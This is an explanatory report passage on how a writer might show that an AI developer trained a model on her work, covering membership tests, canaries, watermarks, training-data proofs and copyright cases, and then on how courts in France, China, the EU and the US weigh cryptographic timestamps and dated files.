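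The writer could compare her essay with essays published after the model's training cut-off, which the model can't have seen. But newer essays mention newer events and people, so a model may predict them less well even if it never trained on hers. This problem made earlier tests look much better than they were. When Shi and colleagues deliberately used training texts that differed in kind from the others, the AUC of some tests moved by as much as 0.42.

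She could compare the published essay with her unpublished drafts. But a finished version is usually more polished, and the model may predict polished prose better. Publication also affects what other people write online. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could have picked "Leo Osborne" instead. A model trained only on Wikipedia would still predict "Harry Potter" better than "Leo Osborne", because Wikipedia has articles about the books. The comparison would wrongly suggest that the model had trained on the novels.

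It is also hard to decide what counts as the same text. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text outside the training data may overlap heavily with one inside it. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that tests often flag close neighbours of real training texts. They describe how an accused developer could discredit an investigator in court by demonstrating this. If the writer's essay closely followed an older one, a test might flag hers because the model had trained on the older one.

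Membership tests can still be useful despite these objections. A high score could reasonably persuade a judge to order the company to search its records, but the score is weak evidence if the company never produces them.

### Tracing an output to its sources

*Influence functions* estimate the effect of a training text without retraining the model. They calculate how the model's parameters would shift if the text had counted slightly more in training, and how that shift would change the probability of a given output. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied an approximate version to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that a typical output didn't come from memorising a handful of texts, and that in larger models the texts that most influenced an output were more often related to it by subject than by wording.

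This is the only kind of test described so far that addresses the fourth point directly, and it could in principle detect the influence of an idea that the model reworded. But it requires the model's parameters and the training text, so the writer would need the company's cooperation or a court order. It is also approximate. Juhan Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that its results for neural networks often differ from the effect of removing the text and retraining the model.

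Searching the training data is simpler. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, takes seconds to find word-for-word matches between an answer from one of the institute's OLMo models and that model's training data. If the writer found her essay there, that would settle the third point, but not the fourth, because a matching phrase might appear in many other documents, and the model might have produced it without any of them. Most commercial developers don't offer such a search to outsiders.

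### A test that needs a timestamp

A writer who plans ahead can get much better evidence with a canary. Suppose before posting her essay, she generates 1,000 random strings, such as "vR8xJ4tG-603d". She picks one at random and hides it in the web page's code, where a crawler will collect it but few people will see it. She puts the full list and her choice in a file, timestamps it, and keeps it secret.

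When the model comes out, she measures its perplexity on all 1,000 strings. If the company didn't train on her page, the published string is no different from the other 999, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest perplexity and a 1 in 100 chance of being among the lowest ten. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in general, with *N* equally likely strings, the chance that the published one is among the lowest *k* is at most *k*/*N*.

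The rule holds for any model because the randomness comes from her choice, not from the training, so nobody needs to know what else the company trained on. For stronger evidence, she can hide two canaries, each chosen from a separate list of 1,000. The chance that both rank first by luck is one in a million.

The timestamp shows that her list existed before the model was trained, so she can't have chosen the strings to suit the model. Without it, she could test thousands of strings on the released model, find 999 with a higher perplexity than the one on her page, and claim that those were her original list.

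The timestamp doesn't prove that she chose the string at random. She might have picked one that looks more like ordinary text, which any model would predict better. She can rule this out by timestamping only the list at 11:00 and then using NIST's public random value for noon to choose the string. For instance, she could divide that value by 1,000 and use the remainder as the string's number, a calculation anyone could repeat. If she runs the test on many essays, she must also disclose all of them, because otherwise she could reveal only those whose results favored her by chance.

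A successful test shows that the model was trained on a copy of her page, or at least on text that included the canary. It doesn't show that the essay influenced the passage she is complaining about. The test requires the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. A court could have the company compute them under supervision, which would take very little computing for 1,000 short strings.

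#### How often a model must see a canary

A model may learn almost nothing from a string it sees once. Matthieu Meeus and colleagues tested this in 2024 with *copyright traps*, made-up sequences they hid in books before training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. They couldn't detect medium-length traps repeated 100 times, but traps of 100 tokens repeated 1,000 times were detectable with an AUC of 0.75.

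Johnny Wei and colleagues studied BLOOM, a much larger model with 176 billion parameters. They used random strings that were already in its training data, many of them digests that programmers had posted online. They could detect a digest reliably if it appeared at least 90 times.

Repeating a string may not help, because developers remove duplicate text before training. If the writer put her canary on 100 pages, a filter that deletes repeated lines might leave one copy or none. Meeus's group tried changing four tokens in each copy of a 100-token trap, so that no two copies were identical. In a model they had trained further on these traps, the AUC fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. A near-duplicate filter could still catch such traps, and many developers also strip out hidden text.

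Canaries therefore suit a newspaper with 10,000 articles better than a writer with one essay, because the newspaper can spread them across its whole site and test them together.

#### Watermarks and STAMP

A publisher can also spread the signal through its ordinary prose. Some *data watermarks* use a secret key to favour certain words, much as TimeMark's watermark for chatbot text does. A model trained on the marked text becomes slightly more likely to use those words. Zhang and colleagues report that this effect is detectable with high confidence when 5% of the training text is marked. That is useful against a company that trains a small model on one publisher's archive, but no single publisher supplies 5% of the text for a large general model.

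In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) propose a test that works with much less text. A language model rewrites each document several times, watermarking each version with a different key. The owner publishes one version and keeps the others private. Later, she checks whether the suspect model predicts the published versions better than the private ones.

Suppose she does this for four paragraphs and gets these perplexities:

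| Paragraph | Published version | Average of private versions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 20 | −2 |
| 2 | 24 | 25 | −1 |
| 3 | 15 | 18 | −3 |
| 4 | 20 | 22 | −2 |

The average difference is −2. To find out whether this could be luck, she first divides the standard deviation of the differences, 0.82, by the square root of the number of paragraphs, √4 = 2, which gives 0.41. She then divides −2 by 0.41 and gets −4.9. By the standard formula, a result at least this far below zero would occur about 0.8% of the time if the model had no preference.

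Rastogi and colleagues tried the method on a billion-parameter model that they trained further on 6.7 billion tokens. These included rewritten questions from four well-known AI tests. Each question appeared only once, and each set made up less than 0.001% of the data. The probability of getting such strong results by luck ranged from 7 in 10,000 to 7 in a million for the sets of questions, and was about 2 in 1,000 for 44 posts from a newsletter. Ordinary membership tests on the same questions did no better than guessing.

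STAMP can work without repetition because it combines faint signals from many passages. In its experiments, 600 questions were enough for consistently strong results. The writer's essay might have 15 paragraphs, which would probably be too few, but a columnist with several years of articles could use the method. In a check for false alarms, none of the twelve comparisons involving text the model hadn't seen was significant at the usual 5% level, although one came close at 7%.

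The owner must accept a machine's rewriting of her prose. Authors preferred or accepted 28 of 40 rewritten abstracts of their own research papers, wanted small changes to 11, and wanted large changes to one. A novelist might accept fewer rewrites. Rastogi and colleagues also used a small model and added the text late in its training, so the results may not carry over to a large model trained from the beginning.

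As with canaries, the owner should timestamp the private versions before publishing. Otherwise the developer could say that she wrote them afterwards and kept only those that the model predicted badly. The test also can't distinguish her site from others that quote it, because a quotation repeats the published wording.

### Evidence from the developer

The company can answer most of these questions far more easily than the writer can. Its crawler logs should show whether it visited her site, and its processing records may show whether a filter later removed her page. A search of the final training data would settle whether the page was included. Records of chats with users show what the model produced, not what it learned from, but they help show whether a passage came from training, a web search or text the user had pasted in.

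Developers have reasons not to volunteer these records, and a claimant may have to go to court to get them. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that The New York Times and other news organisations asked a judge to punish OpenAI for deleting ChatGPT logs. They also accused OpenAI of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their articles.

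Some laws now require developers to publish a summary of their training data. Under the EU's AI Act, the makers of general-purpose models must fill in a template that includes, among other things, a list of the top 10% of the web domains they collected, by amount of content. California has required a more general description of datasets since January 2026. Neither would help the writer much. Her personal site is unlikely to be in the top 10%, and even if it were listed, the summary wouldn't show which of its pages the developer used.

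#### Cryptographic proofs of training data

A developer could commit to its training data before training by putting a digest of every document in a Merkle tree and anchoring the root. If it sorted the digests first, it could later prove either that a document was in the tree or that it was absent. For example, if the essay's toy digest is 24 and the sorted list runs 12, 19, 31, 45, the developer can show that 19 and 31 are next to each other in the tree, so 24 isn't there.

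Such a proof covers only an exact sequence of characters. Developers normally extract the text from a web page and split it into pieces, so the digest of the writer's original file would be missing even if the developers had trained on every word. A useful commitment would have to record the text after this processing, in an agreed format.

The commitment also doesn't show that the model came from this data and no other. In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a way to check this. The developer gives an inspector the data, the training program and copies of the model saved during training. The inspector repeats selected parts of the training and checks that the results match the saved copies. This takes much less computation than training the whole model again, but the inspector has to see the data.

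*Zero-knowledge proofs* could remove that need. They let someone prove that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues demonstrated such a proof for training in 2024, but generating it took about 15 minutes for each training step of a network with only 10 million parameters. Large language models have at least thousands of times as many parameters, and training them takes many thousands of steps.

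### How claimants have shown use in court

The largest settlement so far, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, was based on files that Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, so nobody had to test a model. The lawyers compared the files with copyright records to produce a list of books. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the list has more than 482,000 books, that the settlement pays about $3,000 for each, and that authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website dates the final approval to 20 July 2026.

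A book qualified for the settlement only if it had an ISBN or an Amazon identifier and its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office in time. The owner had to have registered it within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. An author who had timestamped her manuscript but never registered it got nothing from the settlement.

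Authors didn't have to show that their books had influenced Claude, Anthropic's model, or even that Anthropic had trained on them. An earlier ruling in the case had found that training on copyrighted books was lawful but that acquiring pirated copies was not. The settlement is therefore good evidence of what file lists can establish about the writer's second point, but it doesn't help her with the fourth.

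In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, by contrast, the claimant relied on what the model produced. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, showed that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple requests. In November 2025 a Munich court found that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, and concluded that the models had memorised them. It held that both the memorised lyrics and the outputs were copies under copyright law. OpenAI appealed.

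The Munich court could compare lyrics from the training data with the outputs, so it didn't need a membership test. It also didn't need to retrain the model without those lyrics, since nobody would expect a model that had never seen a song's lyrics to recite them. The same reasoning wouldn't help the writer if the model had only made her argument in different words.

#### The New York Times and OpenAI

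The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and a court in Manhattan is hearing its case together with about a dozen others. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the news publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works. In September 2026, both sides asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide the main issues without a trial. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, the judge accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November. He had not ruled by mid-November.

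The parties argue mainly over whether training on the articles was lawful. But OpenAI's brief of 23 October, summarised in PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), also disputes parts of the factual chain. OpenAI says it used Common Crawl's data and applied a blocklist to filter out the publishers' websites. It also says the publishers confuse training with ChatGPT's separate web search, and that its expert found 24 word-for-word reproductions in a sample of 20 million conversations.

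That is about one conversation in 830,000. The figure helps show how often ChatGPT competes with the newspapers by giving readers their text. It is weak evidence about whether OpenAI trained on the articles, because most users never ask for them. If ChatGPT reproduced one long passage from an article with web search turned off, that would be stronger evidence of training than millions of unrelated chats would be against it.

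PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) reports the publishers' argument that the copying was unjustified because the defendants' own experts admit the models didn't need news articles to learn to generalise. This argument may help them legally. But if the models didn't need the articles, models trained without them would have much the same general abilities, and the publishers could hardly claim credit for those. They would have a better case for particular facts and phrases that came only from their reporting.

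Copyright doesn't protect facts, however. In *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts*, experts told Law360 that the news organisations must show either that chatbots use their prose or that AI is diluting the market for human journalism.

### Testing a claim about private chats

The Navier–Stokes dispute is about an idea rather than a text. Tristan Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained on the drafts that he and Levent Alpöge put into Codex.

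The first two points are easier to prove for Buckmaster than for the essayist. Nobody disputes that the pair had key results three weeks before OpenAI's proof. OpenAI also had access to whatever they typed into its product, whereas the essayist must find evidence that a crawler visited her site.

The third point is unresolved. OpenAI's assurance that the model hadn't looked up user data rules out a search during the work, but not earlier training. In its later statement about de-identified data, the company conceded only that the sessions might have been used in training. OpenAI could narrow the question by giving the date of the newest user data used to train the model that produced the proof. If that date were before the pair's first relevant session, training on their chats couldn't explain the result.

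If the sessions did enter the training data, someone would still have to show that they influenced the proof. Mathematicians could check whether the two arguments share something that independent researchers would be unlikely to share, such as an odd intermediate result or the same mistake. Sharing only the most natural route would be much weaker evidence. OpenAI could also run its agents again with a model trained without the sessions. If the agents still found the proof as often, the sessions probably made little difference.

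The pair may also have influenced OpenAI without influencing its model, through the rumours that prompted the company's effort. Knowing that a problem can be solved helps anyone decide where to use a large amount of computing power. Without the rumours, OpenAI might not have tried the problem that September, even if the agents found the proof entirely by themselves. No test on the model could detect that kind of influence, because it would have affected the people who chose the problem.

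## How courts have treated timestamp evidence

Suppose the writer sues the company over the October passage and offers her timestamp of 3 March as evidence. It will help her only if the court admits it, meaning agrees to consider it, and then accepts that it establishes some fact, presumably that the essay existed by that date. That fact must also affect the outcome, which it won't if the company never disputed the date.

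Reports that a court has "recognised" blockchain evidence often mean only that a judge admitted it, which is easy to achieve in many countries. In France, parties to a civil case can generally use any kind of evidence, and the judge decides how much weight to give it, according to *Is blockchain a valid means of proof in intellectual property law* (2026), a guide by the French law firm Dreyfus. The guide describes a blockchain record as "neither presumed reliable nor automatically disregarded".

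The rulings that discuss timestamps mostly concern clothes, photographs and web pages, not AI. The best-known AI cases relied on other evidence, and none required a court to weigh a cryptographic timestamp. The *Bartz* settlement used lists of pirated files, the Munich court in *GEMA* compared song lyrics with ChatGPT's outputs, and the Chinese courts that rejected claims to AI-generated pictures wanted the original prompts.

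### AZ Factory v. Valeria Moda

The leading European case is a copyright dispute over silk pyjamas. The designer Alber Elbaz founded the fashion house AZ Factory with the luxury group Richemont shortly before he died in April 2021. Its Hearts from Alber and Love from Alber ranges carried his drawings of coloured hearts and cartoon self-portraits. The Fashion Law's *AZ Factory Nabs Landmark Win in Blockchain-Backed Copyright Case* (2025) reports that the company sued a French wholesaler, Valeria Moda, in 2022 for selling cheaper clothes with nearly identical patterns. A court in Marseille ruled for AZ Factory on 20 March 2025 (case no. 23/00046).

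AZ Factory had used a service called BlockchainYourIP to anchor digests of the sketches on 5 May and 15 September 2021. A bailiff later certified the entries. French bailiffs are public officers, and courts give weight to their reports of what they observe. *Marseille Court Ruling (2025)*, published by Anchorify, which sells a similar service, dates the bailiff's report to 19 October 2022.

The court used these records to decide who owned the copyright. According to Goodwin's *France Takes Pioneering Step in Recognizing Blockchain Time-Stamping as Proof of Authorship* (2025), the court confirmed that blockchain timestamps certified by a bailiff could establish ownership. Dreyfus reports that the judges also considered social media posts and the trademarks on the garments.

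The court's finding of originality was separate and did not rest on the timestamps. *Journée d'actualisation du droit de l'internet* (Abaoubida, Ameur and colleagues, 2026) prints extracts from the judgment. The court found originality in the "arbitrary and aesthetic" choices behind each design, such as repeating hearts in different colours and sizes, or laying out drawings on the fabric like a comic strip. A judge can see those choices only by looking at the drawings. According to The Fashion Law, originality was not in dispute.

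The court then compared the garments and called Valeria Moda's versions slavish copies. It awarded €1,900 for economic loss, €10,000 for moral damage and €3,500 in legal fees. It also ordered the wholesaler to stop selling the clothes and destroy its stock, with a penalty of €500 for each day of delay.

A judge had authorised a search of Valeria Moda's premises, but the official report of that search, a traditional form of evidence, turned out to be void. AZ Factory therefore had to prove the copying in other ways.

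#### What the dates could show

Both blockchain entries date from after Elbaz's death, so he can't have made them, and neither gives the date he drew the sketches. The entries show that somebody had the sketches by May and September 2021. Other evidence had to connect the sketches to Elbaz, and Elbaz to the company.

French case law may explain why such a date could support a finding of ownership. When a company openly sells a work under its own name and no author objects, courts generally presume, against an accused infringer, that the company owns the copyright. The company still has to show what it was selling and since when. Dated records of the designs, together with labels and social media posts, can help show this. An individual essayist can't rely on the same presumption, but having her name on a published work helps her in a similar way.

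The case also didn't test the timestamps very hard. The wholesaler attacked the validity of the search report, but none of the published commentaries mentions the wholesaler arguing that it had the designs first or that the blockchain dates were false. The ruling is good evidence that a French court will accept an anchor as part of a claim to ownership, but we can infer little from it about how a court would respond if the other side's expert attacked one.

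#### Who has told the story

The boldest account of the ruling comes from Vincent Fauchoux, who represented the winning side, AZ Factory. In *Blockchain and video* (2025), an article for his own law firm, DDG, he described the timestamps as "conclusive proof of anteriority". He argued that the court had relied on them directly and that the bailiff was there mainly to reassure judges who didn't know the technology. His best argument is that the court cited the dates of the blockchain entries and not the date of the bailiff's certificate. But the certificate came more than a year after the entries, so the court would have cited the blockchain dates regardless of what the bailiff added.

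Fauchoux also had a stake in the technology. He had co-founded BlockchainYourIP with his son, according to DDG's *Tribute to Vincent Fauchoux* (2026), published after his death in July 2026. He didn't mention this in his article or in his comment to The Fashion Law, where he praised the service as an "innovative solution". His stake is a reason to give less weight to his account of how much the dates mattered, but not to doubt the dates themselves if the service used a public blockchain, since the stake would not have let him back-date an entry.

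Lawyers emphasise different parts of the judgment. Haas (2025), in *La blockchain au service du droit d'auteur*, agrees that the court used the timestamp as evidence of both date and ownership. Dreyfus stresses that the court treated it as one element in a "block of evidence" and gave it no weight on its own. These readings are compatible, because evidence can support a claim of ownership without being enough to prove it. Writers are safer assuming that Dreyfus is right and keeping their drafts.

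### Chinese cases about what was online

Chinese courts accepted blockchain evidence years before the Marseille ruling. In the two cases that commentators usually cite as precedents for that ruling, the blockchain preserved evidence of the infringement but didn't show who had made the work first.

In *Huatai v. Daotong* (2018), Huatai, a media company in Hangzhou, complained that a website run by Daotong had republished an article without permission. Daotong could have deleted the page and denied that it ever existed, so before suing, Huatai had a service called Baoquan.com save screenshots of the page, its source code and a log of the capture. The service computed a digest of these files and put it in a blockchain. DDG explains that the judges compared the digest of the files submitted in court with the one on the blockchain, found that they matched and corresponded to the right time, and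 considered whether the service was reliable. The court ruled for Huatai.

The blockchain record helped to show what was on Daotong's website on a particular date, but it couldn't show who wrote the article or whether Huatai had the right to sue over it. Huatai needed separate evidence on those points, as it would have if a notary had viewed the page instead.

The Beijing Internet Court dealt with a similar case in 2019. A picture agency, Lanniuzai, sued an investment company that had used one of its photographs in a post on WeChat, a messaging and publishing app. Lanniuzai had saved the post through a blockchain service. The court found that the digest matched a record on the Balance Chain, a blockchain that the court itself runs. It therefore didn't have to trust a company that one of the parties had paid, but the match still couldn't show that the post had been captured honestly.

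The writer in the essay case could use the same method for the model's answer. In October she could have an independent service record the conversation and anchor it, so that the company couldn't later say she had invented the passage. She would need that record to date the alleged copy and her token of 3 March to date the original.

#### Data that was false before it reached the chain

A party can also fake a web page on her own computer and then timestamp it on a blockchain. China's Supreme People's Court addressed this in its Online Litigation Rules, which took effect on 1 August 2021. The rules treat what happened to the data before it entered the blockchain separately from what happened afterward.

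If a technical check shows that the data matches the record on the blockchain, Article 16 lets the court find that nobody has altered the data since it was recorded, unless the other side presents sufficient contrary evidence. Under Article 17, a party with good grounds for doubting the storage can ask the court to examine the service's security, its compliance with official standards, and whether the person offering the evidence had an interest in the service and interfered with the process.

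Article 18 covers the period before anchoring. Suppose a photographer adds one of her pictures to her own copy of a rival's web page, takes a screenshot and anchors it. The digest will match. But if the rival gives evidence or reasons for thinking that the screenshot was false from the start, the court can require her to prove that it was genuine or explain how she got it. The court then considers where the data came from, how she produced and stored it, whether a notary or another third party witnessed the capture, and whether related evidence supports it. If she has no convincing answer and nothing else corroborates the screenshot, the court must not accept it as genuine.

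The Chinese rules match what the cryptography can do. Courts elsewhere could reach the same result by weighing the evidence sensibly, but these rules make it harder for a judge to treat a matching digest as proof that the contents are true.

### Presumptions in the European Union

European Union law gives some timestamps a legal advantage. The 2014 eIDAS regulation sets rules for electronic signatures, timestamps and similar services, and a 2024 amendment added electronic ledgers, which include blockchains. A court can't refuse any of these records merely because it is electronic or lacks the "qualified" status that the regulation defines, but only qualified ones carry a presumption.

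| Record | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| Qualified timestamp | The date and time are accurate, and nobody has changed the data |
| Any other timestamp, such as an ordinary TSA token | Nothing |
| Entry in a qualified electronic ledger | The entries are in the right order, and nobody has changed them |
| Entry in any other ledger, such as Bitcoin | Nothing |

A qualified timestamp must come from a TSA that a national authority supervises and lists, and that an independent body audits at least every two years. The TSA must take its time from a source linked to universal time, and must sign or seal the token. Under Article 41, courts in every member state then presume that the date is correct. If the writer sued in Munich with a qualified token from a Spanish TSA, she wouldn't have to hire an expert to explain how the TSA kept its clock. The company would have to show that something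 had gone wrong, for instance that a thief had the TSA's key in March.

The presumption covers only the date and the integrity of the data, not who requested the token or wrote the text.

A party relying on an ordinary token or a Bitcoin anchor has to persuade the court that the timestamp is accurate. A European court presumes that a qualified token is accurate, even though a Bitcoin anchor has the security advantage of being unaffected by the theft of a TSA's key.

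The 2024 rules won't change this for Bitcoin, because only qualified providers can create and manage a qualified ledger, and Bitcoin has no manager. The ledger presumption is also narrower than the one for timestamps, since it covers the order of entries but not their calendar dates. If two colleagues record rival versions of a story in a qualified ledger, the court will presume that the ledger shows correctly which was recorded first. To prove that the first version was recorded in March, its owner would need other evidence, such as a qualified timestamp.

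#### Italy's shortcut

In 2019, Italy tried to strengthen the legal standing of blockchain records. Under Article 8-ter of Law 12/2019, storing a document with distributed ledger technology has the legal effects of an electronic timestamp under Article 41 of eIDAS. Simmons & Simmons' *Fashion Brands* (2025) quotes the provision and describes this as a presumption of validity.

The Italian provision doesn't clearly extend the presumption of accuracy to ledger timestamps. Under Article 41, qualified timestamps are presumed accurate, while others are only guaranteed to be admissible, and the provision refers to the whole article without specifying which rule applies. The law also required Italy's digital agency to set technical standards for the ledgers within 90 days, but the agency missed the deadline. An Italian author can cite the law in support of a Bitcoin anchor, but a judge may not presume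 that the date is correct.

### US federal rules

In US federal courts, whoever offers an item of evidence must first authenticate it. Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires them to produce enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what they claim it is. This standard is low, because it is met if a reasonable jury could find the item authentic, even if the judge isn't convinced.

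How hard it is to authenticate timestamp evidence depends on what the proponent claims it is. If a writer offers a token as one that a timestamping authority issued for a particular file, an expert can authenticate it by checking the signature and explaining how the system produces accurate results. If she offers the file as a draft she wrote in February, the token isn't enough, and she would normally testify about the draft herself.

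U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence 902(13) and 902(14), which took effect in December 2017, can save a party the cost of bringing technical witnesses to court. Both let a qualified person certify electronic evidence in writing, provided that the other side gets notice and a fair chance to object.

- *Rule 902(13)* covers records that an electronic process generated, such as a TSA's token or an entry in a blockchain. The certificate must show that the process produces an accurate result.
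- *Rule 902(14)* covers data copied from a device or file. The person certifying it normally compares the digest of the copy with the digest of the original.

A certificate under Rule 902(14) shows that the essay on the court's computer is identical to the one on the writer's laptop, but it doesn't give a date. To show a date, the writer needs the timestamp token and a certificate under Rule 902(13).

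The company could still challenge a certified token. Certification "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable," according to the official note to Rule 902(13), quoted in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). For example, the company might accept that the token is genuine but argue that the TSA's clock was a day slow.

#### Hearsay in a timestamped file

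The writer might also face an objection under the rule against *hearsay*, which generally excludes out-of-court statements offered to prove that they are true. The time in a token is unlikely to be excluded as hearsay, because a machine supplied it. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that map coordinates generated automatically by Google Earth weren't hearsay, since only a person can make a statement.

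Courts treat the text in a file differently from its timestamp. Suppose the writer added a note at the end of her essay saying "I wrote this without AI" and timestamped the file on 3 March. The timestamp would show that the note existed by then, but the note would still be her own out-of-court statement, and she couldn't normally use it to prove that she didn't use AI.

One exception suits timestamps well. If she testifies and the company accuses her of inventing her story for the lawsuit, she can answer with an earlier statement consistent with her testimony. The Supreme Court requires that she made that statement before the alleged reason to lie arose. A token from March would show that the note existed before the October model, and therefore before the quarrel. The jury could still conclude that she had lied in March for some other reason.

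### Vermont's presumptions

Federal rules contain no presumption in favour of timestamps, but Vermont has had one for blockchains since 2016 (12 V.S.A. § 1913). It applies to decentralised ledgers, so it does not cover an ordinary token from a time-stamping authority (TSA).

Suppose a writer had anchored her essay with OpenTimestamps. To authenticate the blockchain record without other evidence, she would need a sworn declaration from a qualified person. The declaration must give the dates and times at which the record entered the blockchain and was retrieved from it, and must confirm that keeping such records there was a regular practice. Four presumptions would then apply.

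| What the court presumes | How far it helps with the essay |
|---|---|
| A record verified through a blockchain is authentic | The company could say that the blockchain holds only a value computed from many digests, and not the essay |
| The recorded date and time are when the record was added | This gives her the date of the block |
| The person whom the blockchain identifies as making the entry did make it | A calendar server's operator made the Bitcoin transaction, so the entry doesn't identify her |
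| If the parties agreed on a way to verify records, a certified record in that form shows its contents | She and the company had no such agreement |

None of the statute's presumptions cover the truth, validity or legal status of the contents. If a man anchors a signed statement that he thought of a film's plot in 2015, a Vermont court will presume that he recorded the statement on the date of the block, but not that the statement is true.

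The presumptions are also easy to rebut. The opponent only has to produce enough evidence to support a finding that the date or the identity is wrong, not prove that it is. For a Bitcoin anchor, the statute therefore saves the writer some work on a point that an expert could have settled anyway. If a judge accepts that a weak ledger controlled by a few companies is decentralised, the statute might make more difference, and the presumption could be too generous.

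### Proposed US rules for AI evidence

The federal committee that drafts evidence rules has spent three years on AI and produced two proposals. In May 2026, it decided to send neither forward.

Proposed Rule 707 concerns AI output that a party offers without an expert witness. Suppose a publisher's assistant pastes a novel into an AI detector and prints the score. An expert who relied on that score would have to show under Rule 702 that the method was reliable, but it isn't clear that Rule 702 applies to an assistant who only ran the software. Rule 707 would require the publisher to meet the same test even without an expert, by showing that the score would help the jury, was based on sufficient data, came from reliable methods, and reflected a reliable application of those methods to the novel.

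The version the committee published in August 2025 covered all "machine-generated" evidence. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, warned that this phrase could cover GPS data and surveillance footage. A party might have argued that it covered TSA tokens too. The May 2026 draft avoids the problem by covering only AI, which it defines as systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. Timestamping software, which adds the time to a digest and signs the result, does none of these. The new draft would also normally require an expert to explain how the AI works, although the score itself could then reach the jury without an expert.

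According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026), the proposal had drawn testimony at two hearings and more than 70 written comments. The American Bar Association said it was redundant because existing rules on experts already covered computer analysis. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already using AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could take effect for more than three years.

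#### Rule 901(c) and suspected fakes

The other draft, Rule 901(c), concerns evidence that may have been fabricated with generative AI. The party alleging a fake must first produce enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication, because otherwise lawyers could demand an inquiry into every recording. If that party succeeds, the party offering the item must persuade the judge that it is more likely genuine than not.

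The second step is stricter than the current rule. If the judge thinks a recording has a 40% chance of being genuine, but a reasonable jury might well believe it, the jury would hear the recording under Rule 901(a) but not under Rule 901(c).

The draft covers text as well as pictures and sound, so it could apply to the writer's drafts from February. If the company found evidence that she had generated them with a chatbot, her timestamps wouldn't rebut it, and she would have to convince the judge with other evidence, such as her editor's version history.

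The committee is keeping Rule 901(c) in reserve because judges have seen few such fakes. Furman reports that only fifteen respondents to a survey of federal judges said they had dealt with the issue, though one answer was alarming. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated recording led to an indictment. The government later dropped the charges, and the fabrication became public in open court when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction. Nobody has established that AI produced the recording.

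The committee planned to put both drafts to technical experts at its next meeting, which PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules* lists for 15 October 2026 in Boston. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission for that meeting, says the meeting's purpose was to decide whether the rules were necessary. A day after the meeting, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Meta had warned that fakes could cause difficulties for the courts.

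Neither draft has become law, and their prospects look poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid disagreement over the burden on lawyers and how to define AI. For now, federal judges must apply the ordinary evidence rules to AI output, suspected fakes and timestamps.

### False dates in *COPA v. Wright*

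Most people who want to prove when they wrote something have dated files rather than a cryptographic timestamp. A British case shows how weak those dates can be as evidence. Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist, claimed to be Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin. The Crypto Open Patent Alliance (COPA), an industry group, asked the High Court in London to declare that he wasn't. In March 2024, after a trial of several weeks, Mr Justice Mellor ruled that Wright was not Nakamoto. His written judgment in May found that Wright had forged documents on a grand scale.

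Wright had produced many files and papers that supposedly showed him working on Bitcoin before its launch in January 2009. COPA's experts examined the files' contents and hidden data, along with records that other people held.

| Wright's evidence | The date it was meant to have | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Word-processor documents | Around 2008 | References to fonts that Microsoft released in 2012 |
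| Handwritten notes of a meeting | August 2007 | The notepad's maker hadn't produced that design until at least 2009 |
| A copy of an old hard drive | October 2007 | Traces of editing in September 2023, with the computer's clock set back |
| Typesetting code for the paper that introduced Bitcoin | Before the paper's release in 2008 | An online editor's history, which showed him adjusting the code in late 2023 |

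The fonts and the notepad each proved that a document was made after a certain date. Wright could set his computer's clock to any date, but he also had to keep everything newer than that date out of the file, and one mistake was enough to expose a forgery. He had difficulty explaining away the history of the typesetting code because the company that ran the editor had recorded it.

English procedure gave COPA little reason to fight over whether Wright's documents were admitted. A party is normally taken to accept that a document is authentic unless it gives notice that it wants the document proved. COPA challenged the documents, and the judge considered them in detail instead of excluding them. Wright's forgeries became some of the best evidence against him.

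A genuine timestamp from 2008 would have been much harder to challenge. Commercial timestamping services existed by then, and a token for one of his documents would have ruled out any edit made in 2023, though it wouldn't have shown that he was the author.

The same methods would work on a novelist's draft that is supposed to predate ChatGPT. If the only date on the draft is 2019, from her word processor, an expert can look for a font, a software version or a mention of an event from 2023. Finding none would make her date more credible but wouldn't prove it, because a careful forger could use a 2019 computer and leave out anything newer.

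## How patent offices treat dated records

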